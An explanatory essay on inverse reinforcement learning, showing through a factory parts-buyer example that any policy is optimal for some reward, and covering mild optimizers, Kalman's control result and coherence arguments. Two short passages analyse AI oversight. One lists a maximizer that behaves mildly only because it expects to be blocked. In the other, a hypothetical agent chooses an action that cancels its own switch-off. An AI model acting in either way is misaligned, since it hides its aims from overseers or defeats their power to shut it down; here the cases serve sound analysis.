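# Any policy is optimal for some reward function: what behavior can and cannot show about how an agent optimizes

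## What does it mean to say that an agent's behavior is optimal?

An agent behaves optimally when no other behavior would better achieve its goal. Researchers in economics, control theory and artificial intelligence all build on this idea, and they usually express the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action or transition. Behavior is therefore optimal only relative to a reward function, and the same behavior can be optimal for one reward function and very poor for another. For example, a chess program that gets itself checkmated quickly plays terribly if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but very well if those values are swapped.

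An engineer who knows the reward function can work out which behavior is optimal. Inferring the reward function from behavior alone is harder, partly because any behavior is optimal for some reward function, and partly because an observer rarely knows how the agent gets from its reward to its actions.

Suppose a program buys parts for a factory, and every morning it can follow one of three plans. Under plan A, it orders nothing and gets 0 parts. Under plan B, it places one ordinary order and gets 100 parts. Under plan C, it places orders with every supplier it can reach and gets 10,000 parts. Whenever anyone has watched the program, it has chosen plan B.

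### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces it to work by Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard around 1960. An MDP consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

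Many papers write the reward as R(s, a), a number for each action in each state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let it depend on the next state as well. Averaging over next states turns this reward into R(s, a) without changing the value of any policy, but the two are equivalent only under the transition probabilities used to compute the average. Anyone comparing environments with different transition probabilities therefore has to keep the next state in the reward.

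A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The parts buyer's observed policy is to choose B in the morning with probability 1.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards along the agent's path:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives two steps from now adds 81 to the return. The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The value of an action, Q^π(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in s and then follows π.

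The best attainable values, V∗ and Q∗, satisfy the Bellman equation. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, on the understanding that the agent will choose as well as possible from there on. In symbols:

Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′), where the sum is over next states s′ and V∗(s) is the maximum of Q∗(s, a) over actions a.

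The equation has exactly one solution, even though values appear on both sides. Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses for V∗ shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeating this step from any starting guess therefore converges to that solution.

Suppose the parts buyer gets a reward of 1 for each part on delivery, one step after the order. After choosing plan B, the buyer is waiting for 100 parts. That state has a value of 100, so choosing plan B in the morning is worth 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90. Plan C is worth 9,000 and plan A is worth 0. The value of the morning state is the largest of these, 9,000. Discounting changes the numbers but not the ranking of the plans, so we can ignore the delay in the rest of the example.

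A policy is optimal if, in every state, the agent takes only actions with the highest Q∗. At least one such policy always exists. If several actions share the highest Q∗, any way of randomizing among them is also optimal.

The definition requires optimal actions in every state, including states the agent never visits. Skalse and Abate point out that a policy can therefore earn the highest possible expected return from the start and still fail the definition, because it prescribes a bad action in one of those unvisited states. For example, a buyer might have a foolish rule for days when the supplier is closed. If the supplier never closes, the rule does no harm, but the policy is still not optimal, and an observer who only watches ordinary mornings can't detect the rule.

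### Soft-optimal policies

An optimal policy gives probability zero to every action except the best one, or those tied for best. This makes the model hard to fit to data, because two people in what looks like the same state often choose differently, and one choice of a suboptimal action is enough to refute the model. Economists and machine-learning researchers have therefore both adopted a less strict notion of optimality.

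A soft-optimal policy maximizes expected return plus a bonus for randomness. At each step the agent receives R(s, a) + σH, where H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s) is the entropy of its choice and σ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when it gives all of them equal probability. The policy that solves this problem has a simple form, which machine-learning researchers call softmax and economists call multinomial logit:

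π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ), where the sum runs over all actions a′.

The Q in this formula is a "soft" Q, which obeys a Bellman equation with the smooth expression σ log Σ exp(Q/σ) in place of the maximum. The policy gives every action some probability and gives better actions more. It approaches the ordinary optimal policy as σ shrinks towards zero, and a uniformly random choice as σ grows.

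With σ = 10,000, a soft-optimal parts buyer with a reward of 1 per part picks A and B about 21% of the time each, and C about 57%. With σ = 1,000, it picks C on 99.99% of mornings. No value of σ makes B more likely than C. Softness in this sense describes how random the choice is and has little to do with moderation, though some writers on AI use "soft optimization" for what is here called mild optimization.

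Economics and machine learning arrived at the formula for different reasons. In the economists' version, the agent always picks the best action, without randomizing, but its reward includes passing influences that the observer cannot see. If these follow a bell-like distribution called the type 1 extreme value distribution, the choices look to the observer exactly like softmax. Machine learning adopted the formula to encourage exploration. An agent that learns by trial and error may never discover that a seemingly inferior action is better unless it keeps trying such actions, and the entropy bonus ensures that it keeps trying them.

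Rawat and Rust show that the two problems have the same equations, with the entropy bonus in one equal to the expected value of the unseen influences in the other. They also doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies, and the economists' account does seem more natural as psychology. But both accounts give identical choice probabilities, so no amount of choice data would let an observer distinguish an agent that likes to randomize from one with reasons the observer cannot see.

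Skalse and Abate call an assumption about how reward produces behavior a behavioral model. Their three standard models are optimal policies, soft-optimal policies, and Boltzmann rationality, which applies the softmax formula to the ordinary Q∗. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses noisily but values each action as if all its later choices would be perfect, whereas a soft-optimal agent takes its own future randomness into account. The two models are equivalent for a single decision like the parts buyer's.

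### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave from the rewards it receives. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the rewards from the agent's behavior. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines IRL as finding the reward that best explains either an agent's policy or a record of its states and actions, given a Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward function.

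The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the idea in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to Arora and Doshi, he had in mind computational models of human and animal behavior. He also thought that a reward function transfers to new environments better than a policy does. A small change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function still applies.

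Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell formalized the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that this set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. It always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. To choose among the candidates, their algorithms use a heuristic: they look for a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This yields an answer, but the data don't show that the agent's own reward has that property.

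Much of the later work can be read as an attempt to get useful results despite this problem. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on recovering the expert's reward function but proved that their algorithm's policy would perform nearly as well as the expert under that unknown function. Brian Ziebart and colleagues built IRL on soft-optimal policies, and Rawat and Rust report that their method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-out sample of Pittsburgh taxi trips. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described this approach as the most popular form of IRL. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to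 24%.

Economists began inferring rewards from behavior earlier. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), the agent is Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. According to course notes by the economist Fedor Iskhakov, each bus came into the shop once a month, and Zurcher either gave it ordinary maintenance or replaced the engine. John Rust, who also wrote the 2026 survey with Rawat, treated these decisions as the solution to an MDP and searched for the rewards behind them. His algorithm has an outer loop that tries out values for the unknown parts of the reward function and an inner loop that solves the Bellman equation for each trial to predict how Zurcher would choose. The estimate is the set of values that makes his recorded choices most probable. Economists call these dynamic discrete choice models, and Rawat and Rust find them mathematically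 almost identical to Ziebart's version of IRL. A related method in control theory, inverse optimal control, is older still and began with Rudolf Kalman in 1964.

How much the degeneracy matters depends on the observer's aim. Skalse and Abate note that when the aim is to imitate a good driver, a wrong reward does no harm as long as it helps the imitation. The reward does have to be right when the aim is to learn what someone wants. This second aim is the one that drew attention in AI safety, where Owain Evans and a colleague name Russell as the most notable proponent of using IRL to learn human values.

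### Mild behavior and mild optimizers

The question about the parts buyer goes a step beyond reward, to how the buyer chooses. It needs a few more terms.

A maximizer picks the action with the highest expected return under its reward. If it is rewarded per part and can carry out any of the three plans, it picks C. Maximizers are the standard idealized agent in AI, but Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worried that a reward function may leave out things its designers care about. Her example, from the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market, with no concern for whether it causes a crash.

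A satisficer accepts an option that reaches some threshold and does not look for a better one. With a threshold of 100 parts, B and C are both good enough, and the satisficer takes whichever it considers first.

Taylor's own proposal was the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what a human clerk would do, ranks the actions by utility, and draws at random from the top fraction q. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the same definition. If clerks choose A on 20% of mornings, B on 79.9% and C on 0.1%, the top tenth of this distribution, ranked by number of parts, holds all of C's 0.1% and 9.9 percentage points of B. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore picks B 99% of the time and the extreme action, C, only 1% of the time, which is ten times as often as clerks do.

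Satisficers and quantilizers are both mild optimizers, agents whose way of choosing stops short of maximizing. Mild behavior consists of actions that reach an ordinary level of the goal without extreme measures, such as placing one order for 100 parts. An observer can tell from the orders whether the agent's behavior is mild, but not whether the agent is a mild optimizer, because that depends on how it uses its reward to choose actions. The quantilizer above is a mild optimizer, yet it will buy 10,000 parts on one morning in a hundred, and a maximizer will behave mildly as long as mild behavior scores highest.

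The parts buyer always picks B. What may an observer conclude about how it chooses? The answer matters to anyone who is about to give the buyer a larger budget or a longer list of suppliers. At least three quite different agents would have produced the same record:

- a satisficer with a threshold of 100 parts, which considers the ordinary order first;
- a maximizer whose reward is highest at B, for instance 1 for exactly 100 parts and 0 for any other number;
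- a maximizer of parts that would prefer C, but expects someone to block it and leave the buyer with nothing.

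## Why is every policy optimal for some reward?

A maximizer that gets 1 for exactly 100 parts and 0 for any other number will always choose plan B. That reward looks made up to fit the record, and anyone who knows a policy can make up a reward for it in the same way, however pointless or self-defeating the behavior seems. The proof takes one line if the policy only has to be one of the optimal ones, but more work if it has to be the only one.

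### The zero reward

If R(s, a) = 0 for every state and action, every policy has a return of 0, so all policies are optimal. Any other constant reward works too. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 5 at every step gives a return of 50 whatever the agent does. Under a constant reward, the buyer that always chooses B is optimal, and so is a buyer that always chooses C or one that chooses at random.

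The constant reward proves the literal claim that every policy is optimal for some reward, but only trivially. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call it a pathological case, and it makes every other plan just as good for the buyer as plan B. A more interesting reward would make the observed policy better than every alternative.

### The indicator reward

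Take a deterministic policy π, which picks a single action π(s) in each state, and define

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

An indicator function is 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it fails, so we can call R_π the "indicator reward." *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses it as part of an argument about agents whose rationality is unknown.

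The parts buyer's indicator reward is 1 for choosing B and 0 for choosing A or C. It attaches to the choice and not to the parts, so the buyer gets its 1 even if the delivery never arrives. Treat each morning as one step, with a discount factor of 0.9. A buyer that chooses B every morning has a return of

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If the agent chooses C today and goes back to B tomorrow, it gets 0 today and a return of 10 from tomorrow on. Its total return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 1 less than if it had chosen B today.

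The general proof uses the same two numbers. No agent can get more than 1 per step, so no policy has a return above 10. Since π reaches 10 from every state, the best attainable value V∗ is 10 everywhere. By the Bellman equation, the policy's own action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 in every state, and every other action is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. An optimal policy takes only the highest-valued actions in every state, so π is the only optimal policy. For a general discount factor γ, the two values are 1/(1 − γ) and γ/(1 − γ), which differ by 1.

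The transition probabilities don't affect the calculation because every state has the same value, so it makes no difference where an action leads. The same reward therefore makes π the only optimal policy in every environment with these states and actions. This holds for every discount factor, including γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts.

Cao and colleagues write that a policy is optimal if its action in each state gets any positive reward and the other actions get 0. This is right if the positive reward is the same in every state, but it can fail if the reward varies. Suppose that ordering C once moves the buyer to a bigger warehouse for good, and that following the policy gives a reward of 1 per morning in the small warehouse and 100 in the big one. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing B every morning in the small warehouse is worth 10. Choosing C once and then following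 the policy is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the policy is no longer optimal. To guarantee that the policy is optimal in every environment with this discount factor, the smallest positive reward has to be more than 90% of the largest.

### Policies that choose at random

Now suppose a buyer chooses B on 90% of mornings and A on the other 10%, with no pattern. The value of this mixture is the weighted average 0.9 × Q(B) + 0.1 × Q(A), which is less than the larger of Q(A) and Q(B) unless the two are equal. Under the ordinary criterion, the mixture is therefore optimal only if A and B tie. But then every other way of choosing between them is optimal too, so no reward makes the 90/10 policy the only optimal one.

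One simple reward that makes this policy optimal, though not uniquely so, gives 1 to every action the policy ever takes and 0 to the rest. Here, A and B get 1 and C gets 0. This reward excludes C, but it would be the same if the buyer mixed A and B in proportions other than 90 and 10. If the reward for B rises by a millionth, the tie breaks and the buyer should stop choosing A. Rawat and Rust even write that a mixed policy "cannot be optimal in general", because for almost all rewards a single action is best.

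The soft criterion, which adds a bonus of σ times the entropy of the agent's choice, doesn't have this problem. For a policy that gives every action some probability, take

R(s, a) = σ log π(a | s).

This is the log-policy reward, and σ is often called the temperature. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so every action carries a penalty, and rarer actions carry larger ones. With plan C excluded for now and σ = 1, the 90/10 buyer gets log 0.9 = −0.105 for choosing B and log 0.1 = −2.303 for choosing A. The table compares per-morning figures for this policy and three others.

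| Share of mornings with B | Expected reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.105 | 0 | −0.105 |
| 90% | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 50% | −1.204 | 0.693 | −0.511 |
| 0% | −2.303 | 0 | −2.303 |

Always choosing B avoids the heavy penalty but gives up the whole bonus. Choosing by a fair coin flip earns the largest bonus, but the penalties are larger still. When the agent chooses B 90% of the time, the bonus and the penalties cancel.

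They cancel in every state, for any policy of this kind, and the soft Bellman equation shows why:

V(s) = σ log Σ exp([R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]/σ), where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states.

If V = 0 in every state, the term for next states vanishes and R(s, a)/σ is log π(a | s), so each exponential is π(a | s). These probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so V = 0 solves the equation. Like the ordinary Bellman equation, the soft one has exactly one solution, so the soft value is 0 in every state. The soft Q of an action is then its reward, σ log π(a | s), and the softmax formula turns this back into π(a | s). *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) gives this check. Cao and colleagues get the same reward from a more general theorem, in which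 one can choose any value function and find a reward to go with it. Choosing a value of 0 gives the log-policy reward.

It remains to show that no other policy does equally well. If an agent chooses with probabilities p(a | s) instead, its expected reward plus bonus in that state is

Σ p(a | s) σ log π(a | s) − σ Σ p(a | s) log p(a | s) = −σ Σ p(a | s) log [p(a | s)/π(a | s)].

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise. An agent therefore loses reward in every state where its probabilities differ from π, and it cannot make up the loss elsewhere because no state offers more than 0.

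The construction fails for an action with probability zero, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A buyer that always chooses B therefore isn't soft-optimal for any finite reward, and making its policy the only optimal one requires the indicator reward and the ordinary criterion. For the 90/10 buyer with plan C back on the menu, finite rewards can approximate the policy as closely as desired. A reward of −20 for C lowers its probability to about two in a billion.

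Entropy isn't the only bonus that works. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the entropy term with any other smooth function that is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. A reward and a value for each state again determine exactly one policy. The reward that an observer reads off from a given policy changes with the choice of function, though, so even this reward depends on what the observer assumes about the agent's taste for randomness. (A quantilizer has a similar description, as a maximizer that may not raise any action's probability above 1/q times its base value.)

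### Policies that depend on the past

So far the agent's choice has depended only on the present state. Consider a buyer that alternates between ordering B one morning and ordering nothing the next. If the state is just "morning", this rule isn't a policy, because the same state leads to different actions on different days. A reward for actions in that state could make the alternation optimal only by rewarding both actions equally, and then every other pattern of the two would be optimal too.

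We can fix this by including the history in the state. The single state "morning" becomes a separate state for each possible record of past states and actions, such as "first morning", "second morning after B", or "third morning after B and then A". Each action moves the environment to the state whose record is one entry longer. The next state then depends only on the current state and action, as the Markov property requires, and the alternating rule gives exactly one action in each state. The indicator reward gives 1 for that action, and the proof works as before. The buyer still gets 10 for following its rule and 9 if it deviates once.

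The number of states grows quickly. With three plans there are 59,049 possible records after ten mornings, and infinitely many if the buyer runs forever. The proof still holds because it requires only a ceiling on the reward per step and a discount factor below 1. In practice, much less memory is often enough. The alternating buyer, for example, needs to remember only what it did yesterday. Armstrong and Mindermann use this device to extend their results, which they state for policies without memory. They note that it also covers agents that see only part of their environment, in which case the record is what the agent has observed.

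Enlarging the state can also remove the difficulty with random policies. Suppose the 90/10 buyer rolls a ten-sided die each morning and orders nothing when it shows a ten. An observer who can't see the die sees a random choice. Once the die is in the state, the policy is deterministic, with B on one to nine and A on ten. An indicator reward then makes it the only optimal policy under the ordinary criterion, with no entropy bonus. The die has the same role as the economists' unseen influences, except that economists restrict those by assumption, whereas this reward has to depend on the roll in whatever way the policy does.

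We can also assign a single number, a utility, to each complete history instead of to states. The utility could be 1 if the agent always does what its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. Its utility function returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does in each situation, so the twitching is perfect by that standard. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* says that whatever we have observed an agent do so far, it could have a utility function that ranks this history above all others. Both pieces refer to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who used the observation to argue that maximizing expected utility doesn't by itself make an agent goal-directed.

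A utility over whole histories is slightly weaker than a reward at every step. After one deviation, the history is worth 0 whatever the agent does later, so all its remaining options tie. The indicator reward still rewards correct actions after a mistake, so it determines what the agent should do in every situation, including those it reaches only by mistake.

### What the proof needs

All these constructions rely on letting the reward depend on the state and the action in any way. A model with ten states and three actions has 59,049 deterministic policies. A reward function for that model is a list of 30 numbers, one for each pair of state and action, so it has a separate entry for every action the policy could choose in each state. If the state also includes a history or a die roll, the list grows along with the policy. Restricting the rewards in advance, for instance to those that depend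 only on how many parts arrive, may leave some policies optimal only for a constant reward.

The indicator reward and the log-policy reward are both the policy written in another form. To write down the indicator reward, one must already know what the policy does in every state, and anyone who has the reward can recover the policy by looking for the 1s. The log-policy reward is equally easy to reverse, by dividing by σ and taking the exponential. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point in terms of program length, noting that any program that computes the policy needs only a short addition to compute the indicator reward.

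In chess, by contrast, a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw fits on one line, and someone with enough computing power could use it to work out how to play in positions nobody has ever seen. An indicator reward for a particular chess player would have to contain the player's move in every position, and would be useless in any position where the move was missing.

### What the constructed reward predicts

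A constructed reward carries over to new environments no better than the policy it was built from, so it lacks the advantage Stuart Russell hoped reward functions would have. Suppose the parts buyer's usual supplier goes bankrupt, so that plan B now brings in nothing, and the buyer can tell. A buyer that wants 100 parts would look for another way to get them. The indicator reward still gives 1 for choosing B, so someone using it would predict that the buyer will keep ordering from the bankrupt supplier, as would someone who had simply copied the old policy.

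The log-policy reward has the same weakness. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator because it fits the observed behavior perfectly but differs from the agent's true reward. Under this reward, every state has a soft value of 0, so a soft-optimal agent never has a reason to prefer one future to another. If the agent's true reward made it plan ahead, the log-policy reward includes the results of that planning, as though the agent simply liked the first step of each plan. If the transition probabilities change, the two rewards will generally lead to different behavior.

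Van der Laan and colleagues get new information out of the log-policy reward by also assuming that the agent is soft-optimal for some unknown reward and that the observer knows its discount factor. The log-policy reward then gives the correct difference in expected return between any two policies, provided the discount factor and the transition probabilities stay the same. An observer can also use it to predict what the agent will do if someone removes an option. Suppose a buyer chooses plan A on 10% of mornings, B on 60% and C on 30%. If C disappears, a soft-optimal buyer keeps the six-to-one ratio between B and A, and so chooses B on about 86% of mornings. A different buyer with the same record might replace every C with a B, and choose B on 90%. The record alone can't distinguish the two buyers, so the 86% prediction depends on the assumption of soft optimality.

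### What happens inside the agent

The proof also doesn't show how the agent makes its choices. The parts buyer could be a program with a single instruction, "place the usual order", and no reward in its code. That program is optimal for the indicator reward, and so is a second program that stores the indicator reward, computes the value of each plan every morning and carries out the best one. The two programs behave identically as long as they face only plans A, B and C.

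The two programs can behave differently when someone changes the situation. Suppose the factory intends to switch the buyer off tonight, and a new plan D becomes available that orders nothing today but cancels the switch-off. The indicator reward has no entry for D, so one has to be added. The natural choice is 0, both for D and for every day on which the buyer is off. For the program that computes values, choosing B is now worth 1, because this is the buyer's last morning. Choosing D and then B on every later morning is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so this program chooses D. The program with the single instruction places its usual order, and the factory switches it off tonight.

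## When does "it maximizes a reward" rule anything out?

Saying that an agent maximizes a reward rules out some behavior only once we limit what the reward can depend on. Suppose the parts buyer's reward is a fixed amount v for each part. If v is positive, the only optimal choice is plan C, with its 10,000 parts, and if v is negative, it is plan A, with none. Always choosing B is optimal only when v = 0, and then every plan is optimal. If we know that the reward has this form, that v is positive and that the buyer could have carried out plan C, we can conclude from a single order for 100 parts that the buyer isn't maximizing its reward.

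Now suppose that each extra part is worth less than the last, so that n parts are worth √n, and that each part costs c. Plan A is worth 0, B is worth 10 − 100c, and C is worth 100 − 10,000c. For any c between about 0.009 and 0.1, B is the best plan, and a buyer that always chooses it could be a maximizer after all. The same orders count against maximization under the first class of rewards but not under this one, so the conclusion depends on the reason for choosing one class over the other.

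### Choices that run in a circle

Suppose two of three suppliers, x, y and z, are open each morning. The buyer picks x when x and y are open, y when y and z are open, and z when x and z are open. If the reward depends only on the supplier, each choice is strictly better than the alternative only if R(x) > R(y), R(y) > R(z) and R(z) > R(x). These can't all hold, because together they imply R(x) > R(x). Equal rewards would make all three choices optimal, but they would make every other choice optimal too.

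With three suppliers, the restriction is weak, because six of the eight ways to choose one supplier from each pair fit a ranking. With ten suppliers, there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion ways to choose, but only 3,628,800 rankings. A buyer that flipped a coin for each pair would have roughly a one in ten million chance of fitting any ranking.

The conflict disappears if the reward can depend on the pair as well as the choice. Such a reward gives 1 for choosing x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} or z from {x, z}, and 0 for everything else. This is the indicator reward again, with the pair as the state. The pair can matter for ordinary reasons. For example, z might take over y's stock on days when y is closed, which would make z a better supplier on those days. An observer who sees only the suppliers' names would mistake a sensible buyer for an inconsistent one.

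The buyer also makes its three choices on different mornings, so someone who thinks it maximizes a reward can say that y on Monday is a different option from y on Tuesday. Circular choices count against maximization only if we make an assumption about which options count as the same.

### Linear controllers and quadratic costs

Rudolf Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964) answers the question completely for linear controllers and quadratic costs. A controller tries to keep some quantity near a target. It observes the deviation x and applies a correction u, and it is linear if the correction is a fixed multiple of the deviation, u = −kx. Kalman asked which linear controllers minimize a quadratic cost, the total over time of qx² + u². The first term penalizes deviation, the second penalizes effort, and q ≥ 0 is the weight on deviation relative to effort.

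Suppose a deviation x grows at a rate equal to its size without control, so that dx/dt = x + u, where u is the control effort. With the controller u = −kx, dx/dt = (1 − k)x, and the deviation dies out for any k above 1. If it starts at 1, the total squared deviation is 1/(2(k − 1)), and the total squared effort is k² times that.

| k | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort | Optimal for |
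|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.50 | 3.60 | no q |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | no q |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | q = 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | q = 3 |

The total cost is (q + k²)/(2(k − 1)), which is lowest at k = 1 + √(1 + q). Since q is at least 0, the best k is always at least 2. (At q = 0, we must also require that the deviation die out, since doing nothing would otherwise have zero cost.) A controller with k = 1.5 makes the deviation die out, but it isn't optimal for any cost in the class. Compared with k = 2, it leaves twice the deviation and even uses more effort, because its weak corrections let the deviation last longer.

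Kalman's general theorem covers systems with any number of deviations and a single correction. Under some technical conditions, a stable linear controller is optimal for a quadratic cost exactly when its "return difference" is at least 1 in absolute value at every frequency. The return difference measures how much feedback shrinks the effect of a disturbance, so a value of 2 means that feedback halves the effect. In the example, the absolute value is at least 1 at every frequency when k is 2 or more. An observer who had measured the system and the controller could therefore test for optimality without first guessing the cost.

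The test depends on keeping the two penalties separate. If the cost may also contain the product of x and u, then (u + kx)² is allowed. This cost is 0 when the controller follows its rule, u = −kx, and positive otherwise. Every linear controller is therefore optimal for its own cost of this form, just as every deterministic policy is optimal for its indicator reward.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

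In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues considered a designer who wants a reward that expresses a given task. The reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the present step and not on what happened earlier. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. The researchers proved that each of these three kinds includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

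A case with two states shows why. Suppose the parts buyer alternates between ordering bolts one day and nuts the next, and can order either in metric or imperial sizes. Either system is fine as long as the nuts fit the bolts, so the factory needs a reward function for which "always metric" and "always imperial" are both optimal and the two mixed policies are not.

If "always metric" and "always imperial" are both optimal, metric and imperial must each have the highest Q∗ on bolt days and on nut days, so they tie on both kinds of day. A policy is optimal whenever it takes only actions with the highest Q∗, so the two useless policies, metric bolts with imperial nuts and the reverse, are optimal too. The designer therefore can't choose a reward function that makes only the two matching policies optimal.

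The same reasoning applies to any Markov decision process. A reward determines a set of best actions for each state, and choosing any one of them in each state gives an optimal policy. The factory has four deterministic policies, which form 15 non-empty sets, but only nine of those sets can be built this way. In the model with ten states and three actions, which has 59,049 deterministic policies, about 282 million sets can be built this way, while the total number of possible sets has nearly 18,000 digits.

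Letting the acceptable policies differ in value doesn't help if both must still beat the mixed ones. Write m₁ and i₁ for the rewards for metric and imperial bolts, and m₂ and i₂ for the nuts. Over two days the matching policies earn m₁ + γm₂ and i₁ + γi₂, and the mixed ones earn m₁ + γi₂ and i₁ + γm₂. The two matching policies' values add up to the same total as the two mixed policies' values, so the matching policies can't both beat the mixed ones.

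Adding memory to the state solves the problem. If the state on nut days includes the size of yesterday's bolts, the reward can be 1 for nuts that fit and 0 for nuts that don't. Abel and colleagues gave polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward for a finite environment or show that none exists.

This is all consistent with the claim that every policy is optimal for some reward. A buyer that always orders metric is optimal for the indicator reward that gives 1 for a metric order and 0 for any other. The impossibility concerns what else the buyer would have accepted, which a record of metric orders doesn't contain.

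### The dispute over coherence arguments

A long dispute in AI safety about coherence arguments depends on which rewards or utilities an agent may have. AI Impacts describes these as arguments that an entity can lose things it values if its preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose the buyer's circular choices reflect its preferences, and it holds a contract with supplier x. It will pay a cent to swap x for z, a second cent to swap z for y, and a third to swap y for x. It then has its original contract and three cents less. This series of trades is called a money pump.

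An expected-utility maximizer assigns a number to each outcome and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from the 1940s, gives four axioms that an agent's preferences must satisfy to fit this description. The agent must be able to compare any two options (completeness), its preferences must not form cycles (transitivity), and small enough changes in probability must not reverse a strict preference (continuity). The fourth axiom, independence, requires that mixing the same third option into two options, with the same probability, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

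People often violate the independence axiom. In the Allais paradox, many people choose a guaranteed $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u is the utility of a sum in millions, the first choice requires 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires the opposite inequality, so no utility function over money fits both choices. But if outcomes may include regret, winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million can be worse than winning nothing in the second choice, and the two preferences no longer conflict. Expected utility theory, too, rules out behavior only once we specify what counts as an outcome.

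In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah argues that the bare fact that an agent maximizes expected utility is no sign of danger, because every agent maximizes some utility over whole histories. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither seems to be pursuing a goal, and there is no particular way to exploit either of them. Shah was responding to some writers on AI risk who thought a very intelligent system would be dangerous because it would look to us like an expected-utility maximizer. They reasoned that it would look this way because it would remove any flaw that could leave it worse off, at least any that humans could spot.

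Shah also argues that being intelligent doesn't make a system goal-directed, because it could predict the future very accurately and never use the predictions to choose its actions. He relies on an intuitive notion of goal-directedness rather than a formal definition, but the twitching robot is a clear enough case for his argument to work without one.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo broadly agreed with Shah in 2019 but found the issue more complicated. Much of the complication comes from the difference between states and histories. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and back. If only the final state counts, the traveler has been money-pumped, because they are back where they began with less money. If the history counts, they have had a holiday. Behavior can therefore be sensible even if it looks irrational when judged only by final states,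 but a theory that allows preferences over any history rules out no behavior at all.

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by a philosopher who writes as EJT, challenges an earlier step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows only which preferences a utility function can represent. The claim that agents with other preferences can be exploited for money needs separate money-pump arguments for each axiom.

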